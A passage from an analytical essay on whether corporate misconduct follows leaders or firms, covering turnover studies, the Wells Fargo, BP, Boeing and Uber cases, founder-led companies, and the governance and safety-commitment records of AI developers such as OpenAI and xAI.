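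The effect could also exist but be too small to detect. If 3 in 100 companies faced a shareholder lawsuit each year, we would expect 9 such companies in a group of 300, and a rise to 12 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The executives may also be less of a risk than the word "tainted" implies, since some of them presumably did nothing worse than run a company whose share price collapsed. Companies that can choose among these executives will try to avoid the ones who did something worse.

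### How often leaders go after misconduct

Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2005), in *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting*, studied companies that announced in 1997 or 1998 that they would restate their accounts. Within two years, 60% of them had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of companies of similar age and size in the same industry. If the comparison is fair, more than half of the restating companies that lost a manager would have lost one anyway. Researchers who assume that every manager who leaves after a scandal was dismissed for it will often be wrong.

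Chief executives seem to keep their jobs quite often after a financial fraud. In research led by Aaron Hill, boards were five times as likely to fire a chief executive for personal misconduct as for overseeing a financial fraud, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*. The researchers compared 59 cases of personal misconduct with more than 300 of financial fraud. Hill's explanation is that a chief executive can blame a fraud on somebody else, so the board may fault a subordinate or the organization instead.

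The career penalties for pollution last longer. Lel's *Toxic Chief Executive Officers* covers chief executives whose companies faced enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Terry College of Business' *Toxic CEOs* reports that they were 21.8% more likely to lose their jobs in the year after a penalty. This is presumably a relative increase, so if boards normally fire 5% of chief executives in a year, the rate would be about 6%. These executives were also 3.4% less likely to join another company's board in the following year, and 8% less likely to hold a board seat three years after the penalty. The effects grew between 2002 and 2020, the period Lel studied, and were larger at companies with many socially responsible investors.

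Outside directors can lose their seats too. Ding, Ertimur and colleagues (2023), in *Director accountability for environmental and social failures*, found that directors were more likely to leave companies that had such failures, particularly when the failure reduced the company's value. Unlike Lel, they found no sign that socially responsible funds made a difference. Earlier studies cited in *ESG Issues and Career Prospects of Directors* (Colak and colleagues, 2022) found that directors also lost seats at other companies after frauds, reporting failures and the backdating scandal.

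Tax avoidance is an exception. Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock (2014), in *The reputational costs of tax avoidance*, found little evidence that companies or their top executives suffered after accusations of using tax shelters. The companies also did not reduce their tax avoidance afterward. Shareholders gain from lower taxes, and the people who could fire the executives had little reason to object.

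### Why career penalties are weak evidence about character

Penalties like these show what employers believe, but they don't show that misconduct follows people to a new employer. A board that refuses to hire someone from a company with a pollution scandal may think that the person caused it and would do so again, or that the person is innocent but shareholders would complain. The penalties are heavy when shareholders lose money and light when they gain, which suggests that employers are judging the financial cost more than the person's character.

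The penalties also make it harder to find out, because executives who can't find another job can't be observed at a new company, and those who do find one are unlikely to be typical.

In an invented example, 100 chief executives leave their companies after scandals. Half of them caused the trouble and would do so at any company, while the other half worked at companies that caused it. Other boards can partly tell the two groups apart, so they hire 20 executives from the blameless half and only 5 from the other. Only a fifth of the 25 who move are a danger to their new company, compared with half of the original 100. A researcher who studied the movers would find little repeated misconduct and conclude that scandals are mostly the company's fault.

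The bias can run the other way if only companies with weak controls will hire suspect executives, because the new company's own problems would then look like the executive's. Baer and colleagues found no such tendency for board seats, but Egan and colleagues did find it for financial advisers. When founders keep their posts, there is no departure to study.

### What happens after the chief executive goes

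Few researchers have measured whether misconduct stops when a leader leaves. Most have looked instead at whether investors were satisfied.

Moore, Stuart and Pozner's working paper *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct* (2010) studied companies on a US government list of financial restatements from 1997 to 2006. The list leaves out routine corrections but includes honest mistakes. Of the 642 companies with a first restatement that the researchers could analyze, 190 (about 30%) restated again. The researchers matched 141 of these with 141 companies that had restated only once but were similar in size, profitability and other characteristics, and measured how share prices moved around each announcement.

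In the four days after a company's first restatement, its shares fell by 5.3% more than expected from the market's movements, but by only about 2% more after a later one. Moore and colleagues call this a licensing effect. Once investors expect the worst of a company, more bad news hardly surprises them, so the company has less to lose by offending again.

Replacing the chief executive with an outsider also reduced shareholders' losses. Other things being equal, the four-day return was 4.8 percentage points higher than at companies that had not changed their leader. Promoting an insider made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the company transfers the stigma to the person who leaves. They expected the benefit to be greater for repeat offenders, but had only 23 cases of an outsider arriving before a repeat restatement and couldn't confirm it.

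A company can gain from firing its leader whether or not the leader was to blame. This is a good reason to be skeptical when a board presents a dismissal as proof that it has dealt with the problem. The results don't show that new leaders fail to fix the problem, because the researchers measured share prices and not later conduct.

Even a count of later restatements could mislead. A new chief executive who reviews the books honestly may find and correct old errors, and the correction then appears in the record as a second offense under the new leader. Investors may understand this, which would also explain why they react so calmly. To test whether misconduct stopped, researchers would have to date each misstatement by the year it was made, not the year it was discovered.

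A similar problem affects *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud*, which covers companies that restated their earnings between 1996 and 1999. Companies that replaced their chief executive were more likely to face an SEC action for accounting fraud in later years. But worse restatements also led to more changes of leader, and SEC investigations take years, so many of the later actions may concern the same false accounts that led to the chief executive's departure. The result therefore doesn't show that changing the leader encouraged fraud.

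The quality of the replacement seems to matter. *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?* cites earlier research in which a change of management may not have improved a company's internal controls unless the new chief executive or finance chief was significantly better qualified. This partly supports both explanations, because the controls are part of the barrel but repairing them may have depended on who was hired.

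Clinard and Yeager (1980), cited by Moore and colleagues, found that 38 of nearly 600 large US corporations accounted for 52% of all violations over two years. This concentration fits a lasting firm effect, but most of these companies could have had the same leader throughout such a short period. Companies with more plants also have more chances to break the rules.

### Wells Fargo, BP and Boeing

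Official investigators have examined a few companies in far more detail than any database provides. Wells Fargo, BP and Boeing each replaced a chief executive after a serious failure, then had another serious failure or remained in trouble with regulators for years.

| Company | First failure | New chief executive | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Unauthorized accounts, penalties in September 2016 | October 2016 (insider), October 2019 (outsider) | Federal Reserve limit on growth, February 2018 to June 2025 |
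| BP | Texas City refinery explosion, March 2005 | May 2007 (insider) | Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 2010 |
| Boeing | 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | January 2020 (a director since 2009) | Loss of a door plug in flight, January 2024 |

At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure from sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator and the city of Los Angeles. The Bureau estimated that about 2 million accounts may have been unauthorized. John Stumpf retired as chief executive in October. Tim Sloan, who had been at the bank for almost 30 years, took over, and the bank abolished the sales targets for its branches.

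In February 2018 the Federal Reserve cited widespread consumer abuses and barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and controls. Two months later, regulators imposed a $1 billion penalty on the bank for charging customers for unnecessary car insurance and improper mortgage fees. Most of the conduct behind these penalties dated from before Sloan took over, and the insurance program had ended in 2016. The penalties are therefore much better evidence of the bank's earlier misconduct than of its behavior under Sloan.

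Wells Fargo's controls improved slowly after Charles Scharf arrived from outside the bank. In September 2021, nearly two years into his tenure, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank $250 million, partly because it had not made enough progress in fixing problems covered by the agency's 2018 order. The Federal Reserve lifted its limit on the bank's growth only in June 2025, more than five years after Scharf arrived. This delay suggests that a large part of the problem lay in systems that no new leader could replace quickly.

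BP's case involves accidents, and the question is whether management neglected known dangers. The explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found safety deficiencies at all levels of the company and criticized cost-cutting. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied on injury rates to judge its safety. These rates mostly reflect falls and similar accidents, so they can be low even at a plant with a high risk of explosion.

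Tony Hayward, who had worked at BP since 1982, became chief executive in May 2007 and promised to put safety first. In October 2009, US workplace inspectors proposed an $87 million fine, alleging that BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as agreed. BP disputed this and later paid $50.6 million to settle part of the case. In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated it (2011) found that BP still focused more on the safety of individual workers than on the dangers of the process, and described its safety lapses as chronic.

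This looks like an effect of the company itself that persisted almost three years after the change of leader. But the commission also blamed the rig's owner, Transocean, and the contractor Halliburton, and thought the failures cast doubt on the whole industry. If other companies drilled in much the same way, part of the cause was common to the industry rather than specific to BP. The change of leader was also less complete than it appears, because Hayward, before becoming chief executive, had run the division that later drilled the well.

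Official accounts of Boeing's first failure differ. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. A report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee (2020) blamed production pressure, faulty technical assumptions and a culture of concealment. But when Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration in January 2021, prosecutors attributed the deception to two of its technical pilots. They said the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

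David Calhoun replaced Dennis Muilenburg as Boeing's chief executive in January 2020. Four years later, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (2025) found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and not put back the four bolts that held it, and that nobody had recorded the removal. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and called the factory's problems with handling removed parts repetitive and systemic.

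In February 2024 an expert panel reporting to the FAA found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. In May the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement by failing to set up an effective compliance program. Boeing said it had honored the terms. These findings point to a bad barrel, but the same fault may not explain both why Boeing misled a regulator about software and why it lost track of four bolts. The two failures have little in common besides the company and perhaps the pressure to deliver planes.

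The three cases refute the strongest bad-apple claim, that removing the person at the top is enough, but they can't show how often this fails. Wells Fargo, BP and Boeing are famous partly because their troubles continued, whereas investigators have no reason to write about a company that replaced its leader and then behaved well. If 100 companies changed their chief executive after a scandal and 20 had another, an author who chose three of the 20 would find a failure rate of 100%.

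Their size is also misleading, because a company with hundreds of sites or millions of customers will have another failure of some kind within a few years under almost any leader. To estimate how often failures recur after a leader is replaced, researchers would need to list companies at the time of their first failure, before anyone knew what came next, and compare those that replaced their leader with similar ones that didn't. The restatement figures come closest because they include the companies, about 70%, that did not restate again before the list ended, but Moore and colleagues don't break that figure down by whether the company had replaced its chief executive.

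## Founder-led companies

A founder hires the first staff, decides what earns a bonus and chooses what rules to set, if any. If the company later does wrong, the conditions inside it, the "barrel", may be to blame, but the founder may have largely created them. The distinction between bad apples and bad barrels fits most chief executives better because they take over a company that someone else has already shaped.

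Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, went to prison for defrauding investors, is an extreme example of wrongdoing at a founder-led company. *A Fish Rots from the Head Down*, a case study of the company, describes how a founder influences employees' responses to fraud, leading some to resist and others to become complicit, and rejects the view that such a fraud is simply one person's overreach. The University of St. Gallen's summary of the study adds that a start-up can have few layers of management and still concentrate information and decisions in its founder.

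### How long founding choices last

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley, typically about six years old. The researchers asked founders whether they had started with a model of how to organize the company, and classified the answers by what would keep employees there (love of the company, interesting work or money), how the company would choose them and how it would control their work. This allows 36 combinations, but the answers clustered around five. In the most common model, the company hired people for specific skills, gave them challenging work and relied on their peers to keep them in line. Such a company may have few formal checks on misconduct.

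The researchers followed annual staff turnover at more than 100 of the companies between 1991 and 1995. When leaders changed the employment model, more employees left, apparently mostly senior ones, and the departures reduced later revenue growth. A founder's choices may therefore last partly because changing them drives out staff and slows growth. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, a later study of Silicon Valley start-ups, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue that changing the employment model destabilizes a young company more than replacing its founder with an outsider does. If so, a board may find it easier to remove a founder than to change the founder's employment model.

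This evidence is limited because founders described their original plans years later, only 173 of the 376 companies the researchers approached took part, and the outcomes didn't include misconduct. The fact that change is very disruptive is also a reason to expect founding choices to last, but it doesn't show that they do.

Nelson (2003), in *The persistence of founder influence*, looked for lasting influence by comparing companies at the time they went public. Some still had a founder as chief executive and others did not. A difference between the two groups could come from the founder's presence, so it wouldn't show what remains after the founder leaves.

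*Founder-CEO Presence and Post-IPO Outcomes* (Honjo and Ikeda, 2026) examined companies on Japan's junior stock markets that changed their chief executive after listing. If founders leave a lasting mark, companies that a founder led to the stock market should still differ from the others under a new boss. The study found no significant difference in profitability, market valuation or growth. Among companies that kept their chief executive, those run by founders grew faster. This counts against a strong lasting effect of founders on business results, though habits such as hiding bad news could be harder for a successor to change than a growth strategy.

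### Do founder-led companies break more rules?

Studies of founder-led companies conflict. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Every founder needs a second-in-command. Here's why* (2026) describes research by Bradley Hendricks, Travis Howell and David Welsh, who used data on 504 listed companies and surveyed 217 start-up founders. Listed companies run by founders had higher rates of fraud, corruption and other harmful conduct. *Entrepreneurs and Corporate Social Irresponsibility* (2024), which seems to be an earlier version, suggests that founders can identify so closely with their company that they come to see moral norms as obstacles to its goals.

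Zhong, Ren and Ren (2022), in *Founder CEOs, personal incentives, and corporate social irresponsibility*, also start from founders' attachment to their companies but predict the opposite. They argue that founders avoid irresponsible conduct because it could damage the company's image and long-term prospects. Both arguments could be right about different kinds of misconduct, since a founder who cares deeply about the company has good reason to avoid a scandal but may also do almost anything to prevent bankruptcy.

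Abebe and Acharya's *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations* (2022) covers companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 2009 to 2018. Those led by founders had fewer major environmental violations, but the relationship reversed as companies got older.

The results for securities law are also mixed. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023) uses records of confidential SEC investigations from 1997 to 2016. The sample has 26,751 annual observations of 2,882 companies, and the SEC investigated the company in 4.4% of those observations. The rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for companies run by founders, a relative increase of 18%. Yet these companies did not face more accounting enforcement actions, and their risk of securities lawsuits was 11.5% lower. The SEC was more likely to investigate founders who attracted more Google searches, so founders' fame may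 explain part of the gap.

Bai and colleagues also studied companies whose founders left because of death or illness. After the founder left, the likelihood of an investigation fell by 18 percentage points (they also give the figure as 15%). But only about 5% of founder-led companies faced an investigation in an average year, so the companies in this test must have had an unusually high rate beforehand for it to fall that far. The result is probably weak evidence about founders in general.

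Evidence on workplace safety is less direct because it concerns powerful chief executives rather than founders specifically. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (Haga and colleagues, 2021) used 31,924 annual observations of individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Employees had fewer injuries and illnesses where the chief executive had more power from formal position (structural power), but more where the chief executive's power came from owning shares. Founders often have both kinds of power, so the result doesn't tell us whether their workplaces are safer.

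All comparisons between founder-led companies and others depend on which founders are still in charge. Founders usually have to give up control to raise venture capital, so those who still run a large listed company are the ones investors didn't replace. Their companies also tend to be younger and may be in different industries. The studies adjust for some of these differences but can't adjust for all.

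Hendricks and colleagues found fewer ethical problems where the founder had a strong second-in-command. The deputy may restrain even a founder with risky habits, which would support the bad-barrel explanation. But a founder who is willing to hire such a deputy may have been more careful to begin with.

### Founders are harder to dismiss

Leone and Liu (2010), in *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms*, studied 96 newly listed companies with accounting irregularities. Among the chief executives, 49% of non-founders left, compared with 29% of founders. The sample is small. If founders ran half of the companies, about 24 non-founders and 14 founders would have left.

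Companies whose chief executive was a founder were more likely to dismiss the finance chief instead. Those finance chiefs were also less likely to face SEC enforcement, and more likely to find another job, than those dismissed from other companies, which suggests that some of them took the blame for someone else. A finance chief's dismissal may therefore reflect the founder's power more than the finance chief's own responsibility, which matters to anyone who checks executives' records.

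Boards may also have respectable reasons for keeping a founder, who often knows things about the company that nobody else does.

### One founder, one company

Suppose Vale founded a company called Elm and has always run it. Elm has 9 violations a year, and the baseline is again 4, so Vale's person effect and Elm's firm effect must add up to 5. As in the example of Reed and Alder, no amount of data from Elm alone can show how much of the 5 is due to each effect.

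| Vale's person effect | Elm's firm effect | Elm under Vale | Elm under an ordinary successor | Vale at an ordinary firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Elm under Vale has 9 violations in every row, so a customer or regulator who only needs to know what to expect while Vale runs Elm can use the joint record without knowing the cause. More years of data do improve that prediction. If violations happen independently, a yearly count of 9 typically varies by about 3 in either direction by chance, while a nine-year average varies by only about 1.

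The joint record is much less useful for rare disasters. If a company has had no serious failure in five years, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 failures a year, since at that rate it would go five years without one about 5% of the time (e^(−0.6 × 5) ≈ 0.05).

Studies of many companies have the same problem. Bai and colleagues did not give each company its own constant, because founder status rarely changes within a company. Their 18% gap therefore comes from comparing different companies and may partly reflect the kinds of companies that founders run.

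The split becomes important once Vale leaves, because Elm could then have anything from 4 to 9 violations a year under an ordinary successor.

If Vale starts another company, even the correct split may give the wrong forecast. Suppose the middle row of the table is correct, but Elm's firm effect of 3 includes 2 violations from a bonus scheme that Vale designed. If Vale introduces the same scheme at the new company, that company will have 8 violations (4 + 2 + 2), not the 6 the table gives for an ordinary firm. Investors in a founder's second company should therefore ask who designed the incentives at the first one.

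A founder can also lose control without leaving, for example when investors gain a majority on the board. Vale would still be chief executive but might no longer be able to overrule the compliance department. The additive model can't account for this change because in it a person's effect is the same however much power that person has.

### When incentives change

The argument that the joint record is enough while founder and company stay together assumes that the temptations also stay the same. A second hypothetical founder, Wren, runs a company that also has 9 violations a year. Vale's violations come from carelessness, which has little to do with what is at stake. Wren breaks rules for profit, and so far there has rarely been much to gain. When a competitor threatens both companies, Vale's violations stay at about 9 while Wren's rise to 15, although their past records were identical.

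So the cause can matter even if nobody leaves. A joint record predicts conduct only under conditions like those in which the company earned it, and young companies can outgrow those conditions quickly. Abebe and Acharya found that the founder-led companies that looked better on environmental violations when young looked worse when older. The most informative years in a record are those in which keeping the rules was expensive, because good conduct that cost nothing doesn't distinguish a principled founder from one who has not yet been tempted.

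### Uber before and after 2017

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 under pressure from investors. Dara Khosrowshahi, an outsider, replaced him later that summer, but Kalanick stayed on the board until the end of 2019.

Several official actions concerned Uber's conduct under Kalanick. In January 2017 Uber agreed to pay $20 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it had exaggerated how much drivers could earn. In September, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license, citing among other things how the company reported serious crimes and checked drivers' backgrounds. Neither body made a finding against Kalanick personally.

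The two leaders' periods differ most clearly in how Uber handled a data breach. In 2016 hackers obtained data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and did not tell the FTC, which was already investigating its data security. The new management disclosed the breach in November 2017. In a 2022 agreement with federal prosecutors, Uber admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach, and the prosecutors credited the new leaders for disclosing it. The disclosure looks like an effect of changing the people in charge, but new leaders have less to lose by revealing a secret they inherited, so it doesn't show how they would handle a failure of their own.

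Other problems arose or continued at Uber after Kalanick resigned. In March 2018 one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) blamed the car's operator for not watching the road, and found that Uber's self-driving unit had an inadequate safety culture. The unit dated from Kalanick's time, but it decided in the autumn of 2017, after his resignation, to put one operator in each car instead of two. In 2022 an Australian court ordered Uber to pay A$21 million for misleading customers about cancellation fees and taxi fares. Uber admitted the conduct, which ran from at least December 2017 to 2021.

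London comes closest to a repeated test, because its transport authority examined Uber's local business repeatedly. A court gave Uber a short-term license in 2018, but the authority refused to renew it in November 2019 after finding that unauthorized drivers had put their photos on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. In September 2020 a court ruled that Uber was fit to hold a license despite its past failings.

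In 2019 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said it had reasonable cause to believe that Uber had permitted a culture of sexual harassment and retaliation. The resulting $4.4 million settlement covered January 2014 to June 2019, which includes about two years under Khosrowshahi, so the finding can't be attributed only to him or only to his predecessor.

These cases are too few and too different to estimate how much the individual leader matters. They suggest that Uber became more open with regulators after 2017, while some of its safety controls stayed weak. But Uber's incentives also changed. It was preparing for its May 2019 public offering, and by then a lost license or a hidden data breach could harm it far more than when it was a young company trying to enter new cities.

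## The record of AI developers and their founders

Founders still run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. That business was a separate company, xAI, until SpaceX bought it in early 2026. It is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, but most of its record dates from its time as xAI.

| Developer | Founder in charge | Who can remove the founder |
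|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board of the nonprofit that controls it |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of whose members a trust elects |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk | In practice nobody, since Musk holds most of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | In practice nobody, for the same reason |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | The management of Google's parent company, Alphabet |

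Musk's position is the strongest. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported, just before SpaceX's stock market listing in June, that Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82% of the votes. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Hassabis has no such control, because Google has owned DeepMind since 2014.

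According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another share, which gives its trustees no economic stake but lets them elect a majority of the board. On paper, the trust's directors could therefore dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

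OpenAI's board is the only one of the five to have dismissed its founder, and the dismissal lasted less than a week. A nonprofit board still controlled the company in April 2026, but its new members were pressing the company to deliver returns to investors. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dismissal.

Disputes over control go back to OpenAI's early years, when Musk was one of its leaders. Documents from a 2026 trial show that OpenAI executives worried in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). Musk later suggested folding OpenAI into the carmaker Tesla. He accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had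 sued too late. It therefore didn't decide whether his accusation was true.

### Voluntary commitments and how to score them

Most of the promises that follow are voluntary, so a developer that misses one has not broken the law. A developer that openly rewrites a promise has arguably not broken the promise either, although anyone who relied on the old wording is no better off than if it had.

The newest scored comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the developers in six areas. The overall score is the average across areas on the US grade scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

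| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |

For the eight developers in both editions, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.96, nearly all of which comes from the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other five, the correlation is only about 0.14, so their order isn't reliable. The graders were also mostly the same both times, and the five founders were in charge throughout, so the scores don't show whether people or companies cause the gap between the top three and the rest.

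The scores are a rough measure of safety reliability, meaning how likely a developer is to keep its commitments when doing so is costly. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and can't verify most of it. A company that promises little will score badly even if it keeps its word, and one that promises a lot may get credit for untested promises. Some indicators also reward agreement with a particular view of the risks. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

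The scores are still useful for checking whether a developer stands out from its competitors. But the comparisons below cover only five founders, one brief dismissal and one group of staff who left to start a competitor, which is too few cases for a statistical test.

### Musk's companies

Musk is the only one of the five founders with a long record at several large companies. If Musk's person effect is large, xAI would probably treat its safety commitments much as Tesla and SpaceX treat their regulators. If firm effects dominate, his companies would probably behave differently depending on their controls. If competition between AI developers is the main cause, xAI would probably treat its commitments much as OpenAI and Anthropic treat theirs.

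Several US regulators have acted against companies that Musk runs. In September 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading Tesla's investors by tweeting that he had secured funding to take the company private. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations, and Musk stepped down as Tesla's chairman. In 2023 a jury found neither of them liable to shareholders who had sued over the same tweets.

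In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but updated the software. In September 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed $633,009 in fines against SpaceX for allegedly using unapproved facilities and procedures for two launches in 2023. SpaceX rejected the allegations, and Musk accused the agency of overreach.

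xAI's record on its own commitments is weak. In May 2024 it joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It published a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the final version came out only that August. TechCrunch reported in May that the deadline had passed without any acknowledgment from the company.

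The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some useful analysis of threats in xAI's framework. But the framework doesn't link crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release, or specify who has the authority to make that decision. The reviewers also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In 2026, for the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

xAI's score also suffered from reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of others, including minors. In January 2026 the social network X, which belongs to xAI, said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Musk said at the time that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

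Competition alone can't explain these results, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the same market and both scored at least 1.6 grade points higher. A person effect would produce roughly this pattern, in which companies in different industries go ahead before the checks are complete.

But the evidence for a person effect is weaker than it first appears. Carmakers and rocket companies deal with regulators constantly, and nobody has compared Tesla and SpaceX with similar companies under other leaders. Two of the three cases are about the companies' conduct and don't show what Musk himself decided. In Kutter's data, chief executives with more violations of one kind had only slightly more of another, so a dispute over launch procedures is weak evidence of how someone will handle AI safety. SpaceX has also met demanding safety standards under Musk. NASA certified its Crew Dragon spacecraft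 to carry astronauts in 2020, after years of close outside review.

A simpler explanation for xAI's low score may be its age. The three developers with failing grades in July 2026, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, under different founders and on three continents. Young companies have had less time to hire safety staff and write procedures. xAI also now has the same owner as the rocket business, so any future resemblance to SpaceX could come from that owner's rules and staff as well as from Musk.

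### OpenAI before and after November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Staff threatened to leave in large numbers, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, according to Fortune (2024).

The episode therefore provides almost no evidence of how OpenAI would behave under another leader. The people around Altman did change, first most of the board and then, in 2024, much of the senior safety staff. If OpenAI's conduct depended on those people, its commitments should have weakened after they left, whereas little should have changed if its conduct depended on Altman or on the company's lasting habits. If competition drove its conduct, its commitments should have weakened more gradually, and those of other developers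 should have weakened too.

Accounts conflict over why the board acted. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in the 2026 trial that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then on the board, testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's shortcomings as a leader. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, answered "Not always" when asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she had thought Altman honest, according to The Standard's *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*.

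Altman disputes this account. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026).

When Altman returned, OpenAI promised an independent review of his removal. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its powers. But it found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

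WilmerHale concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or statements to investors and customers. If that is right, the dismissal is not direct evidence that he neglected safety commitments. It still matters for safety, because a board that doubts what its chief executive says can't easily check whether the company is keeping its promises.

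Outsiders cannot verify much of this because OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report (OODA Loop, 2024). The committee that hired WilmerHale also belonged to the new board, which had an interest in ending the dispute. However, the summary includes findings that favor the old directors, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that those directors had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

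The dispute returned in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, that the reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such an important role. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the article's account of continuing safety and alignment problems at OpenAI.

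Altman called the article "incendiary" but wrote that he was not proud of being averse to conflict, or of having handled himself badly in the dispute with the old board, which had caused "a huge mess for the company". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* also reports that he apologized to people he had hurt.

Several people who worked closely with Altman have made similar complaints about his candor, some of them under oath, so the complaints deserve weight. But the complaints are not independent. Sutskever and Murati took part in the events of 2023, and Sutskever, Murati and Amodei have all founded competing companies. Complaints about a leader's candor are also different from evidence that the leader broke a safety commitment.

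OpenAI's handling of safety staff gives more direct evidence. In July 2023 the company promised that, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then would go to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and said its work would continue in other research groups. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Former staff told reporters that the team had never received the promised share of computing power.

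That same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to agree never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to the shares, was embarrassed by it and would fix it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. The practice had begun before the dismissal and continued after it until the journalists exposed it, so the change of directors apparently made no difference.

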